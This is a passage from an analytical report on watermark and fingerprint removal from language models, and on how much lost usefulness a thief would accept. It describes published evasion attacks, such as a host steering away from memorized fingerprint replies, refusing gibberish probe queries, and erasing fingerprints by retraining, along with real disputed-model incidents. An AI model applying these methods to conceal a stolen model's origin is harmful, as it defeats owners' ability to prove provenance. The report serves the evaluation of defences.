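For proving ownership, moreover, the owner doesn't have to identify every passage. If a test flags a share $p$ of a derived model's passages and a share $\alpha$ of unrelated ones, then among $N$ independent passages the number flagged will be about

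$$\frac{(p-\alpha)\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

standard deviations above chance. After Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a distilled KGW mark on mathematics, the test flagged 21.4% of its mathematics passages at a 1% false-alarm rate. Someone trying to identify a single passage would consider that mark mostly removed. An owner who collected 100 passages would expect about 21 flags instead of one, which is more than 20 standard deviations above chance.

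This calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate is accurate for text from innocent models. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this assumption when they tested their marked model's text with ten wrong keys, which flagged between 0.8% and 1.4% of passages. OpenStamp's score on unmarked text varies with the source, so a model owner using it would have to check the threshold against many other models before combining results.

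"Removed" should therefore mean different things for different claims. If the aim is to label every piece of generated text, an 80% detection rate is a reasonable minimum, and many ordinary changes remove the mark by that standard. If the aim is to prove ownership of a model, the mark is gone only when the owner can't tell the derived model from one not derived from theirs, using as many passages as they can realistically collect. By that standard, the distilled KGW mark was probably gone when the merged model was 90% unmarked original, because the test then flagged 4% of passages at a 5% false-alarm rate.

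Modification can also strengthen a weakened mark. Scharff and colleagues designed a training method that blends the model with its unmarked original at every step and adjusts the marked weights so that the blend still carries the mark. They fine-tuned one copy of the trained model on mathematics and another on German, which reduced detection on German text to 39.8% and 17.1% respectively. Merging the two copies equally raised detection to 70.4%. The merged model also scored 64.8% on the broad exam questions, compared with about 62% for each copy, so a thief who merged them to get a better model would have made the mark easier to find.

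### When fine-tuning improves the model

The stealing loss is negative if the derived model is better than the source model, which can easily happen with language models. In the study by Scharff and colleagues, training on mathematics raised the score on a benchmark of hard mathematics problems from 42.0% to 47.1%, while detection on mathematics text fell from 95.8% to 21.4%. The loss is −5.1 points, so the removal meets the usefulness requirement even if no loss is allowed.

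The same model lost between 0.6 and 4.7 points on the other six benchmarks, so it would meet a five-point limit on every task. The version trained to resist merging would fail that limit. It gained six points on the hard mathematics problems but lost more than five on four other benchmarks. Its watermark had weakened almost as much, with 24.4% of mathematics passages flagged. The two models differ on the limit because fine-tuning did slightly more damage to the second model's other abilities, not because its watermark held up much better.

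Some of the improvement after fine-tuning may come from repairing damage done by the watermark. Zhao and colleagues gave a model strong GaussMark noise and then trained it on ordinary web text. Over 1,000 steps, detection fell from 97.0% to 72.6% and perplexity improved from 5.79 to 5.37. The unmarked model's perplexity went from 4.92 to 4.97 after 200 steps on the same kind of text, so that text did not obviously improve a model without a watermark. For such a heavily marked model, removing the watermark goes along with better writing, so a limit on lost quality does not protect the owner.

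When fine-tuning teaches a new skill, the improvement can instead hide a real loss. Suppose an attack lowers a model's mathematics score by three points and the thief's own training then raises it by eight. The derived model scores five points higher than the source model, but it would have scored eight points higher without the attack. A fairer comparison is with the source model after the same mathematics training. If the training itself removes the mark, the useful comparison is with an unmarked model trained in the same way, but Scharff and colleagues don't report that comparison.

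Whether fine-tuning makes a stolen model better or worse can also depend on the thief's customers. After the French fine-tuning, the model's French text was much easier for the judge to predict (perplexity fell from 5.46 to 4.14). Its score on French exam questions barely changed, from 58.9% to 58.7%, but its score on the same kind of questions in German fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. A thief would therefore have lost almost nothing when serving French-speaking customers, but would have a much worse model than the original for German-speaking ones.

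## Language model fingerprints and the trade-off between evasion and usefulness

A thief who sells access to a stolen model may be able to hide its fingerprint without changing its weights. If the owner can only send queries and read replies, interfering with those queries or replies may be enough. In September 2025, Nasery and colleagues tested this kind of evasion on ten fingerprinting schemes, using open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with about one billion and eight billion parameters.

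Their thief has the fingerprinted weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the owner's secret queries and has no other model as good as the stolen one. Because the method is public, the thief can fingerprint a practice model and rehearse on it. The attacks exploit four weaknesses:

- Most schemes teach the model fixed replies to secret questions. The host can steer the model away from its most probable answers, which usually include the expected reply.
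- A memorized reply has an unusually high probability. A host who interferes only when the model is suspiciously certain leaves most customers' answers unchanged.
- Some schemes search for strings of text that provoke a particular reply. These strings look like gibberish, so the host can refuse to answer them.
- A watermark that the owner trains into replies on one subject, such as medicine, leaks into other text. The host can estimate which words it favours and counteract it.

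In one of the fingerprints, the owner asks about the function of a bougainvillea's thorny branches, and the marked model's reply begins with the preset word "Every". Under a mild attack, the model replied that the thorns protect the plant from herbivores, which is a better answer than the fingerprinted one. Interference doesn't harm the thief on a question like this, but it does when the most probable answer to a customer's question is the right one.

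### Reading a utility–evasion curve

Nasery and colleagues ran each attack at many strengths, without limiting how much usefulness the model could lose, and plotted the attack success rate against normalized utility. The attack success rate is the share of the owner's queries that fail to identify the model. Normalized utility is the base model's average benchmark score under attack divided by its score without the attack. The four benchmarks are IFEval (following precise instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and TriviaQA (short factual answers).

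The success rate also depends on how the owner compares a reply with the expected one. The strictest rule requires the reply to begin with the expected text. A more lenient rule allows that text anywhere in the reply, and the most lenient requires only a keyword. The invented figures below show how to read the resulting curves.

| Strength of attack | Utility kept | Evasion under the strict rule | Evasion under the lenient rule |
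|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 99% | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 96% | 100% | 60% |
| Strong | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| Very strong | 82% | 100% | 100% |

If a reader allows a 5% loss of usefulness, only the first two rows count. Within that limit, the thief evades the strict rule completely and the lenient rule 60% of the time. With a 10% limit, evasion of the lenient rule rises to 90%. When the owner switches from the strict rule to the lenient one, the loss of usefulness needed for complete evasion rises from 4% to 18%. If a study published only the results for a 5% limit, readers could not work out the results for other limits, which was the problem with the discarded attacks on image classifiers.

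The matching rule also made a large difference in the real experiments. Against a scheme called Instructional Fingerprints, the simplest attack succeeded for about 80% of queries when the reply had to begin with the expected text, but only 38% when a keyword anywhere in the reply counted as a match. But an innocent model could easily use the word "every" in a reply about a plant, so an owner who accepts the word anywhere needs rarer words or more matches before accusing anyone.

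The curves somewhat favour the thief, because Nasery and colleagues matched each attack to a known scheme. A thief who doesn't know which scheme the owner used might have to combine several kinds of interference, and the losses in usefulness could add up.

### Results for the ten schemes

The paper's summary reports complete evasion for eight schemes, 94% for EditMF and 65% for the domain-specific watermark. For some schemes these figures assume a strict matching rule, and the detailed experiments give lower evasion rates when the owner accepts looser matches.

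| Scheme | What the owner accepts | Evasion | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint | not relevant (host refuses the queries) | 100% | almost none |
| Instructional Fingerprints | keyword anywhere | 100% | under 5% |
| Perinucleus | expected text anywhere | 100% | under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | closely similar wording | 100% | under 10% |
| Chain&Hash | expected text anywhere | 95% | under 6% |
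| FPEdit | expected text anywhere | about 90% | about 10% |
| EditMF | keyword in a reply to any of several paraphrases | about 95% on a Qwen model, 70% on a Llama model | very little |
| Domain-specific watermark | statistical test of each reply | 65% | 8% |

Under these rules, the thief completely evades six schemes instead of eight. The number also depends on the loss limit. If the thief may lose at most 1%, only the three schemes with gibberish queries fail completely. Instructional Fingerprints and Perinucleus also do at 5%, and Implicit Fingerprints does at 10%. The general finding holds at any of these limits, because even at 1%, three published schemes fail against a defence that needs very few resources.

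An attack success rate below 100% may still leave the owner with a good case. Chain&Hash had 128 fingerprints in this experiment, so 95% evasion leaves about six matching replies. If an innocent model gave the expected word by chance once in 100 questions, it would produce six or more matches in 128 questions only about once in 500 tests. Whether the thief has escaped depends on how many matches the owner needs, which the success rate doesn't measure.

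The domain-specific watermark shows this more clearly. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained a model to favour a secret set of words when it writes on one subject or in one language. In their method, the owner collects the replies to 1,000 queries and tests them together, whereas Nasery and colleagues tested each reply separately. After the attack, 35% of replies still passed a test that unrelated text passes 1% of the time. Unless the replies largely repeat one another, an owner who pools 100 of them would still have overwhelming evidence, as with the marks that fine-tuning had only weakened. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that more queries would help the owner, but say the thief might then notice the subject and block it.

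### What a 5% loss can hide

Suppose a model scores 60% on each of the four benchmarks, and an attack lowers its TriviaQA score to 48% but leaves the other three unchanged. The average falls from 60% to 57%, so normalized utility is still 95%, but a service that mainly answers factual questions would have lost a fifth of its correct answers.

The example is invented, but Nasery and colleagues did find that TriviaQA was the most sensitive of the four benchmarks. Their suppression attacks alter only the opening of each reply. A model can recover from an awkward opening in a long mathematical solution, but not in a one-word factual answer, which has nothing after the opening. The researchers plot each benchmark's results separately, so readers can check how much the damage varies.

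Normalized utility also gives more weight to benchmarks on which the model already does well, because it divides one average by another. If the base scores on four benchmarks are 80%, 70%, 60% and 30%, a 20% relative loss on the third lowers normalized utility by 5%, but the same relative loss on the fourth lowers it by only 2.5%. The hardest benchmark counts least, even though it is where a good model most clearly outperforms a mediocre one.

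Guessing also limits how far an attack can lower the average. GPQA-Diamond offers four possible answers to each question, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. A model with one billion parameters probably does little better than that, so an attack can hardly lower its score on this benchmark. If that model scored 25% on GPQA-Diamond and 45% on each of the other benchmarks, about a sixth of its total score would remain after almost any attack.

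Some losses wouldn't appear in the average. Gloaguen and colleagues used French as the secret domain in their main experiments. They note that a thief who discovered this could refuse all French queries, which they consider a significant drawback for the thief. The service would lose all its French-speaking customers, but normalized utility would barely change because the four benchmarks are in English.

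### Damage from the fingerprint itself

The harm that normalized utility leaves out, which the owner does by adding the fingerprint, can be much greater than a few per cent. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, reproduced the French watermark on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and compared two kinds of test:

| Measure | Base model | Fingerprinted model |
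|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on French benchmark tasks | 64% | 61% |
| Quality of French stories, scored from 1 to 10 by GPT-5 | 7.76 | 3.73 |
| Perplexity of French stories | 4.63 | 28.27 |

Benchmark accuracy fell by 5% of its original value, and the story score fell by more than half. The change shows little in answers to multiple-choice questions because the watermark mostly affects which word the model picks when many would fit. Gloaguen and colleagues had reported small losses on benchmarks, and Hwang and colleagues found that the figure they labelled perplexity was actually the model's average uncertainty about the next token, which rose only from 2.15 to 3.08.

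Leaving out this damage could understate or overstate how much the attacks reduce the model's usefulness. A thief who serves the fingerprinted model starts with its damaged French. But an attack that counteracts the watermark may also repair some of that damage, while the same attack on the base model can only add distortion. Measuring the fingerprinted model with and without the attack, and reporting the base model's score alongside, would show the actual effect.

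The curves for a frontier model are also hard to predict. Nasery and colleagues found that larger models lost less utility, which suggests that a frontier model might lose even less, but they did not test models that reason at length or use tools. A model that operates software may have to begin its reply with an exact command, so a small change to the opening could make the step fail. If interference made 1% of steps fail and a task needed 50 successful steps in a row, the model would finish only about 60% of its tasks. A loss that looks negligible on short questions could be unacceptable in a product that works on its own for hours.

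### What MEraser counts as preserved performance

A thief can also try to erase a fingerprint from the weights, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues did in *MEraser* (2025). Unlike Nasery and colleagues, they state in advance that the thief must keep more than 90% of the baseline accuracy and spend less than 10% of the original training cost. Their attack retrains the model in two short stages, using fewer than 1,000 examples in total. The first stage breaks the link between secret queries and replies, and the second repairs the damage.

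The experiments tested three kinds of fingerprint on each of three models with about seven billion parameters. In all nine cases, the fingerprints had stopped working by the end of the first stage, so the second stage served only to satisfy the usefulness requirement, which it did with varying success. The table gives the perplexity of the models with Instructional Fingerprints.

| Model | Fingerprinted | After erasure | After repair | Overall change |
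|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.80 | 17.33 | 7.31 | +52% |
| Mistral | 4.09 | 15.85 | 6.87 | +68% |
| AmberChat | 4.26 | 25.20 | 9.10 | +114% |

Zhang and colleagues say the repaired models' perplexities are close to those of the fingerprinted models, which is hard to accept for these three. (A later comparison in the paper gives 4.62 before and 4.72 after for what appears to be the same Llama 2 case, a rise of 2%.) For the other six combinations, perplexity was 18–52% lower than in the fingerprinted model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fingerprinting had overfitted the models and that retraining partly undid this. Comparing the repaired model with the fingerprinted one may therefore make the attack look better than comparing it with an unmarked model would.

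The paper also reports only slight losses on SciQ, a set of science questions, and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. These benchmarks are better evidence of usefulness than perplexity, but the 90% requirement is weak for this kind of test. Most SuperGLUE tasks have two possible answers, so guessing earns about 50%. A model that scored 60% could fall to 54% and still keep 90% of its accuracy, while losing more than half of its advantage over guessing. Applying the requirement to accuracy above chance would make it stricter and easier to interpret.

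The two studies thus use similar descriptions for different measurements. The loss of "under 5%" in the work of Nasery and colleagues is an average over four tasks on a model that never had a fingerprint. In *MEraser*, preserved performance means small changes from a fingerprinted model on other tasks, with perplexity sometimes doubling. We can't tell from these numbers which attack would leave a thief with the better model.

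### An 80% floor for agent skills

*SkillCODER* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets an explicit minimum for usefulness, but it protects agent skills rather than models. Agent skills are written instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a particular job, such as reviewing code. A thief can steal the text, edit it and run it on any suitable model, without taking any model weights. Formally, the edited skill must keep at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the original's utility. In most of the experiments, it must keep at least 80% of that utility and the required format.

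The mark makes the agent respond to special queries with a hidden sign of ownership and a code that identifies the buyer who leaked the skill. The table shows some of the stronger attacks.

| Attack | Utility kept | Correct ownership decisions | Correct buyer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buyers compare copies and standardize the differences | 92.1% | 96.2% | 74.8% |
| Another model rewrites the skill | 87.1% | 96.1% | 83.7% |
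| A model that knows the scheme removes suspicious text | 84.7% | 87.9% | 76.4% |
| Three buyers compare copies and delete the differences | 79.8% | 86.4% | 62.9% |
| The host strips extra material from every output | 64.9% | 92.4% | 62.4% |

The last two attacks fall below 80%, one of them by only 0.2 points. Excluding them would hardly change the conclusion about ownership, because the attack that uses knowledge of the scheme stays above the floor and damages the mark almost as much. A 90% floor would have a larger effect, leaving only the first attack in the table and raising the lowest rate of correct ownership decisions from 87.9% to 96.2%. The more lenient 80% floor is appropriate for Huang and colleagues because they are defending a mark.

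The same floor would be much too loose for a general language model if it applied to an average. With four benchmarks and equal starting scores, a model with a 20% average loss could have lost 80% of its accuracy on one benchmark and none on the other three. An average is less misleading for a skill that does one kind of job. Even so, the protected skills had already lost about ten points out of 100 in quality on the open-weight models before any attack, so a thief's edited copy could be noticeably worse than the author's original skill.

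### Fingerprints and attacks since 2025

Owners have responded mainly by relying less on exact replies. *Towards Secure Model Sharing with Approximate Fingerprints*, an earlier workshop paper on the same kind of attack, recommended approximate matching. Hwang and colleagues pool many replies, as Gloaguen and colleagues do, which lets them make the watermark much sparser. They favour a secret word only if the model already scores it almost as high as its first choice. In one setting on the eight-billion-parameter model, perplexity was only 2% higher than the base model's, and the pooled test still scored 17 standard deviations above chance. They checked the watermark against different prompts and sampling settings, quantization, pruning and fine-tuning. They didn't test it against a host who tries to learn the watermark and counteract it, so it is only a guess that such small changes in word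 choice might be harder to learn.

Other new schemes also focus on ordinary changes to the model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports high detection rates on around 700 fine-tuned or quantized versions of five models. *Construction-Driven Injection* considers a host who blocks odd-looking queries, but its ownership check requires the reply to begin with the expected text, which Nasery and colleagues found to be the easiest matching rule to evade.

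*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* tests an attack in which a thief obtains half of the secret queries and fine-tunes the model to forget them, while also training on normal answers to keep the model useful. With enough training, the leaked fingerprints disappeared completely, but the others weakened less, especially when the owner had spread the signal over more queries.

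Attacks have also improved. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) combines a fingerprinted model with two helper models of similar size and reports that the group suppresses the fingerprints while maintaining performance. The main experiments use Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models as helpers, and some of the fingerprinted models are older and probably weaker, so the group's performance may come largely from the helpers. A fair test of usefulness would compare the group with the two helpers alone.

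*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme whose tolerance for interference we can calculate. The owner asks 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers, and reads the pattern of answers as a coded name. The original model would already give half of the expected answers, so those answers should show no unusual confidence for a host to detect. The code divides the answers into 24 groups of eight and can recover the name if at most eight groups contain an error. The name survived every test of fine-tuning, merging, pruning, quantization and altered prompts, but the threat model doesn't cover a host who tampers with the answers.

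Suppose a host consistently reversed a random share of all two-choice answers, and that the service had been right on 90% of such questions.

| Answers reversed | Accuracy for customers | Chance that the owner recovers the name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% |
| 5% | 86% | 58% |
| 10% | 82% | 2% |

A real attacker would probably choose more carefully which answers to change and lose less accuracy. With this crude method, a thief who loses four points of accuracy escapes in 42% of cases, and one who loses eight points escapes in 98%. An eight-point loss exceeds the five-point limit from the classifier studies but would be acceptable in a study that requires a thief to keep 90% of the original accuracy.

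## Leaked and disputed models and what was changed in them

Removal experiments show what an attack could do to a model, while real incidents can show what people who reuse a model without permission actually do to it and how much performance they give up. A fair amount of public detail is available on three incidents, each involving a different model: miqu-1-70b, a leaked Mistral model; Llama3-V, which its developers withdrew because it resembled a Chinese model; and Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, whose origin is disputed.

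In a theft, someone takes weights that the owner never gave them. In a leak, someone with authorised access passes the weights on. Missing attribution means building on openly available weights without crediting their developer. The Mistral case was a leak, and Llama3-V was a case of missing attribution, as the Huawei case would be if the accusation is true. None of the three involves the kind of thief described in watermarking studies, who obtains a private model and tries to remove its watermark.

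### miqu-1-70b

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model with 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

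Mistral said the leaked copy was both quantized and watermarked. Mensch didn't say who had quantized it, what kind of watermark it carried or whether the watermark helped Mistral trace the leak. If Mistral supplied the model already quantized, the employee may have changed nothing, in which case the stealing loss would be zero. If the employee quantized a full-precision copy, the loss would be the drop in quality from rounding.

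The *miqu-1-70b* upload by miqudev contains a five-bit file of 48.8 gigabytes, a four-bit file of 41.4 gigabytes and a "two-bit" file of 25.5 gigabytes, which works out at 2.9 bits per weight. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would take up about 140 gigabytes. Some people were happy to use the two-bit file, although Gloaguen and colleagues stopped at four bits in their tests of much smaller models. *miqu 1 70b*, a blog post by the software company Second State, describes running the two-bit file on a small office computer, where it correctly answered a trick question that Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model got wrong. One question is almost no evidence of quality, but it suggests that a model can be useful at a precision that a researcher would rule out.

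The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, in most community tests, and beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only as a service, in some. Second State reproduces a user's report that it came just behind Mistral Medium on a conversation test. Many users concluded that it was Mistral Medium. If they were right, quantization had reduced its performance only slightly, but Mensch called it only "an old model", and Mistral may have improved the commercial version since.

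152334H published the most detailed scores for *miqu-1-70b-sf*, a version of the five-bit file converted back to 16 bits so that standard software could run it. Conversion doesn't restore the precision lost in rounding, so a weight rounded from 0.1234 to 0.12 becomes 0.1200. The converted model averaged 76.59% over six benchmarks on a public leaderboard. 152334H also ran four of those benchmarks separately on the same weights.

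| Benchmark | Leaderboard | 152334H's own run | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.70% | 70.43% | 2.73 |
| MMLU (broad exam questions) | 75.49% | 74.01% | 1.48 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a description) | 88.61% | 86.90% | 1.71 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 85.32% | 79.87% | 5.45 |

For the last three benchmarks, the leaderboard showed the model some worked examples first and 152334H showed it none. Both runs on GSM8K used five examples, so the gap between their scores must come from other differences in the set-up or from chance. On WinoGrande, the difference in set-up alone changed the score by more than the five points that Lukas and colleagues allow a thief to lose. Calculating miqu's loss would therefore require a score for Mistral's unquantized original under identical settings.

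The leaker did little to hide the model's origin. The model card, *miqu 70b*, gives the prompt format as Mistral's, and users quickly guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". These clues and Mensch's statement publicly identified the model. There is no sign that the watermark was needed for this, or that anyone tried to remove it. Mensch proposed an edit to the model card, commenting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't ask for the files to be taken down.

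Most people who built on the leak wanted a more capable or more convenient model. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a version with 103 billion parameters, made by interleaving the model's layers with copies of themselves. A change that large might well damage a watermark, but the version's maker openly named miqu as the parent model and kept the Mistral prompt format.

### Llama3-V

Three developers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, released Llama3-V, a model that takes images as well as text, on 29 May 2024. They claimed that it could be trained for $500 and surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4V. Within days, users pointed out that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-source model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University.

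In *Did Stanford's Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, a condensed repost of the evidence, Java Tech Enthusiast reports that the two models' code differed only in variable names and that Llama3-V ran on MiniCPM's code without modification. This establishes shared code and compatible weights. Both models could also read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient texts written on bamboo strips, and they made the same mistakes. This obscure shared skill is evidence that the weights had a common origin, because Liu Zhiyuan, ModelBest's chief scientist, said in TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model* that his team had never published its scans and annotations of the slips.

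Java Tech Enthusiast reports that on 1,000 images of the slips, Llama3-V made 236 errors, MiniCPM made 194, and both models made errors on 182 of the same images. The other cells of this table are calculated from those three figures.

| | MiniCPM right | MiniCPM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V right | 752 | 12 |
| Llama3-V wrong | 54 | 182 |

If the errors had been independent, both models would have misclassified about 46 of the same images. Even unrelated models tend to fail on the same hard images, so 46 is too low a baseline. But the two models gave identical answers for 87% of the images, far more than any other pair in the test. Both were right on only 752, so they must have given the same wrong answer about 118 times, which is much harder to explain by difficulty alone.

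These figures also give the only measured loss of accuracy in the three cases. Accuracy was 80.6% for MiniCPM and 76.4% for Llama3-V, a loss of 4.2 points, or 5.2% of the original accuracy. That would meet the five-point limit from the classifier studies and the requirement to keep 90%, but narrowly fail a relative limit of 5%. The gap is unlikely to be chance, because Llama3-V got 54 images wrong that MiniCPM got right, while the reverse happened on only 12. But the test covered one unusual task, and Llama3-V may have lost more or less accuracy on the ordinary images its users cared about.

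Random noise in the weights may have caused the loss. IT Services Circle reports in *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, another condensed repost, that the differences between the two models' weights followed a normal distribution with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.0014. Java Tech Enthusiast describes a separate check in which adding a little noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

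Whether 0.0014 is small depends on the size of the weights. Suppose they have a standard deviation of $w$ and someone adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $s$. The correlation between the old and new weights is then

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}.$$

If the weights are typically ten times as large as the noise, the correlation between the original and altered weights is 0.995. A check for identical files would miss the match, since every number has changed, but a comparison of the weights would hardly be affected. Judging by Christ and colleagues' theorem on blind changes, adding such noise would also be a poor way to remove a watermark.

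Someone may have added the noise to hide the copying, but brief further training could also leave small differences. Accounts also conflict on how much was renamed. Java Tech Enthusiast implies that the names of the stored weights differed, whereas TomoshibiAkira (2024) writes in a comment in *Compare MiniCPM and LLaMa3V weights*, a script for checking the weights, that the names were the same. The changes look to me more like a light disguise than an attempt to remove a watermark, and none of the evidence against Llama3-V relied on a watermark.

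The two Stanford students apologised and took the model down. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* quotes them as admitting that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's. This is not an admission that they copied the weights, though the bamboo-slip results are hard to explain otherwise.

### Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. On 4 July, an entity called HonestAGI published an analysis accusing Huawei of deriving the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Huawei allegedly used "upcycling", which means turning an existing model into a larger one, typically by copying parts of it into several experts, and training the result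 further.

zhangxinyue (2025) describes two pieces of evidence. HonestAGI found a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters, the weights that determine how a model relates one token to another. Huawei's published code also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". HonestAGI further alleged, according to Dunya News' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*, that Huawei had fabricated information in its technical reports and made false claims about its investment in training.

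Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said that Pangu was not the product of further training on another manufacturer's model, that the lab had made key innovations in the architecture, and that this was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*, 2025). The lab also said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

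The copyright notice fits both accounts, because a developer can reuse code without reusing weights. The correlation is more relevant, but it compares distributions instead of individual weights. Shuffling a long list of weights leaves its distribution unchanged but reduces its weight-by-weight correlation with the original to about zero, so two models can match on one measure and not on the other. A correlation of 0.927 is strong evidence only if independently trained models rarely reach it. Setting a decision threshold for a watermark likewise requires knowing how often independently trained models would reach it.

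*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, follows a standard that requires official documentation naming the parent, a check of the saved model files or an authoritative third-party analysis to establish descent. Similar weights are not enough. Huawei's denial doesn't settle the matter either. Saved copies of the model from early in training would be much better evidence, since a model trained from scratch starts with random weights and an upcycled one starts with its parent's.

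If HonestAGI is right, this is by far the largest of the three modifications, because the model grew from 14 billion parameters to 72 billion and received extensive further training. The stealing loss could then be negative, as it was for some of the fine-tuned language models. If Huawei is right, there is no derived model, so there is no loss to measure. HonestAGI accuses Huawei of concealing the model's origin, not of erasing a watermark, and someone trying hard to conceal the origin would presumably have deleted the copyright notice.

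### Which copies come to light

Building on another developer's weights is ordinary practice when disclosed. Chang and colleagues examined 46 models from NVIDIA's Nemotron family in one catalogue and found that 36 (78%) had documented base weights from Qwen (27) or Llama (nine). These models are a selection from one company. The study covers declared origins and does not estimate how many developers leave theirs undeclared. Some omissions are probably innocent. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that businesses rarely keep records of how they alter the models they download.

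Undeclared copies are difficult to find even with good tools. Chang and colleagues found each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours in a catalogue by comparing weights. Qwen models made up 20.9% of the neighbours of Nemotron models with Qwen base weights and 11.9% of the neighbours of those with NVIDIA's own base weights, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalogue. Although the averages differ clearly, the shares for individual models ranged from 7% to 33% in both groups. On a second measure, based on behaviour, at least one documented descendant of Qwen had no Qwen model among its 100 nearest neighbours. The researchers designed these comparisons to test patterns across groups, and a high share for a single model such as Pangu would prove little.

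Cisco's own tool does better when it compares two specific models. Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage* reports an accuracy of 96.4% and an F1 score of 0.963 on 111 pairs, with four related pairs missed. Those figures imply that the tool found 52 of 56 related pairs and raised no false alarms. The missed pairs involved extreme distillation or major structural changes. A thief trying to escape detection would aim for such changes, so they will be underrepresented among known cases.

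The distortion can be large. Suppose that 80 copies of a model are almost unchanged and lose one point of accuracy, while 20 others are thoroughly disguised and lose eight points. If half of the first group and one in 20 of the second are discovered, the public record will contain 40 of the nearly unchanged copies and one of the disguised ones. The average loss in the record will be about 1.2 points, half the true average of 2.4. The record could also overstate the usual loss, because a skilled thief might disguise a model with almost no loss of accuracy, as the best attacks on image classifiers did, while clumsier copies are discovered.

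ModelBest's chief technology officer said in an interview by Yang, Hu and Wang, *98年“AI天才”、面壁智能CTO曾国洋*, that the company first learned of Llama3-V from GitHub users. People pay that kind of attention to public models that seem impressive, so a mediocre copy may never be compared with the original. Outsiders could also examine the files of all three disputed models because the models were available to download. They could not do this if a thief only sold access to a stolen model.

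The incidents can show that some people accept a particular loss, such as the rounding in a two-bit file, but not the largest loss a careful thief would accept, because nobody in these cases is known to have had to choose between keeping a watermark and keeping performance.

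## How much loss a thief would accept

The studies' limits on lost performance range from nothing to a fifth of a model's usefulness, and few researchers explain their choice. Several give a reason for stealing a model. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Nasery and colleagues, and Lukas and colleagues all assume that the thief neither has nor could train an equally good model. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, want tampering with a mark to be so difficult that a thief would do better to pay a reasonable licence fee.

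All four compare the stolen model with whatever the thief could use instead. None of them uses the comparison to set a rule for how much loss is acceptable, but such a rule follows from it fairly directly.

### The decision rule

Let $V(q)$ be what a model of quality $q$ is worth to the thief. The source model has quality $q_S$, the derived model $q_D$, and the best alternative $q_B$. The best alternative is the best model the thief could use without the stolen one, whether bought, downloaded or trained. Removing the mark costs $C_R$ and the alternative costs $C_B$, and both figures include computing, data and labour. The derived model is worth having if

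$$V(q_D) - C_R > V(q_B) - C_B.$$

If every point of quality is worth the same amount $v$, the largest loss the thief would accept is

$$\ell_{\max} = (q_S - q_B) + \frac{C_B - C_R}{v}.$$

The first term is the gap in quality between the source model and the alternative. The second is the money the thief saves by stealing, converted into points.

Suppose a source model scores 90 and the best alternative scores 84. Removing the watermark costs $2,000, the alternative costs $5,000, and each point is worth $1,000 to the thief. The thief would accept a loss of up to nine points, six for the gap in scores and three for the $3,000 saved. If someone then releases a free model that scores 88, the gap shrinks to two points and removing the watermark costs $2,000 more than using the free model. The tolerable loss falls to zero, even though the stolen model and the attack are the same.

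A fixed limit of five points or 10% can't account for this. It may still be useful for comparing attacks, but it doesn't show whether anyone would want the resulting model.

### A small classifier

In 2021, Lukas and colleagues priced their ImageNet experiments at $0.43 per hour on a rented graphics processor. Training a ResNet-50 from scratch took about 100 hours and cost $43. Transfer learning, their most effective single attack, took 23 hours and cost about $10. They concluded that computing costs would hardly deter anyone.

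The table applies the rule to three thieves who all use the $10 attack. The value of $1,000 per point, the nine-point gap and the licence fee are invented.

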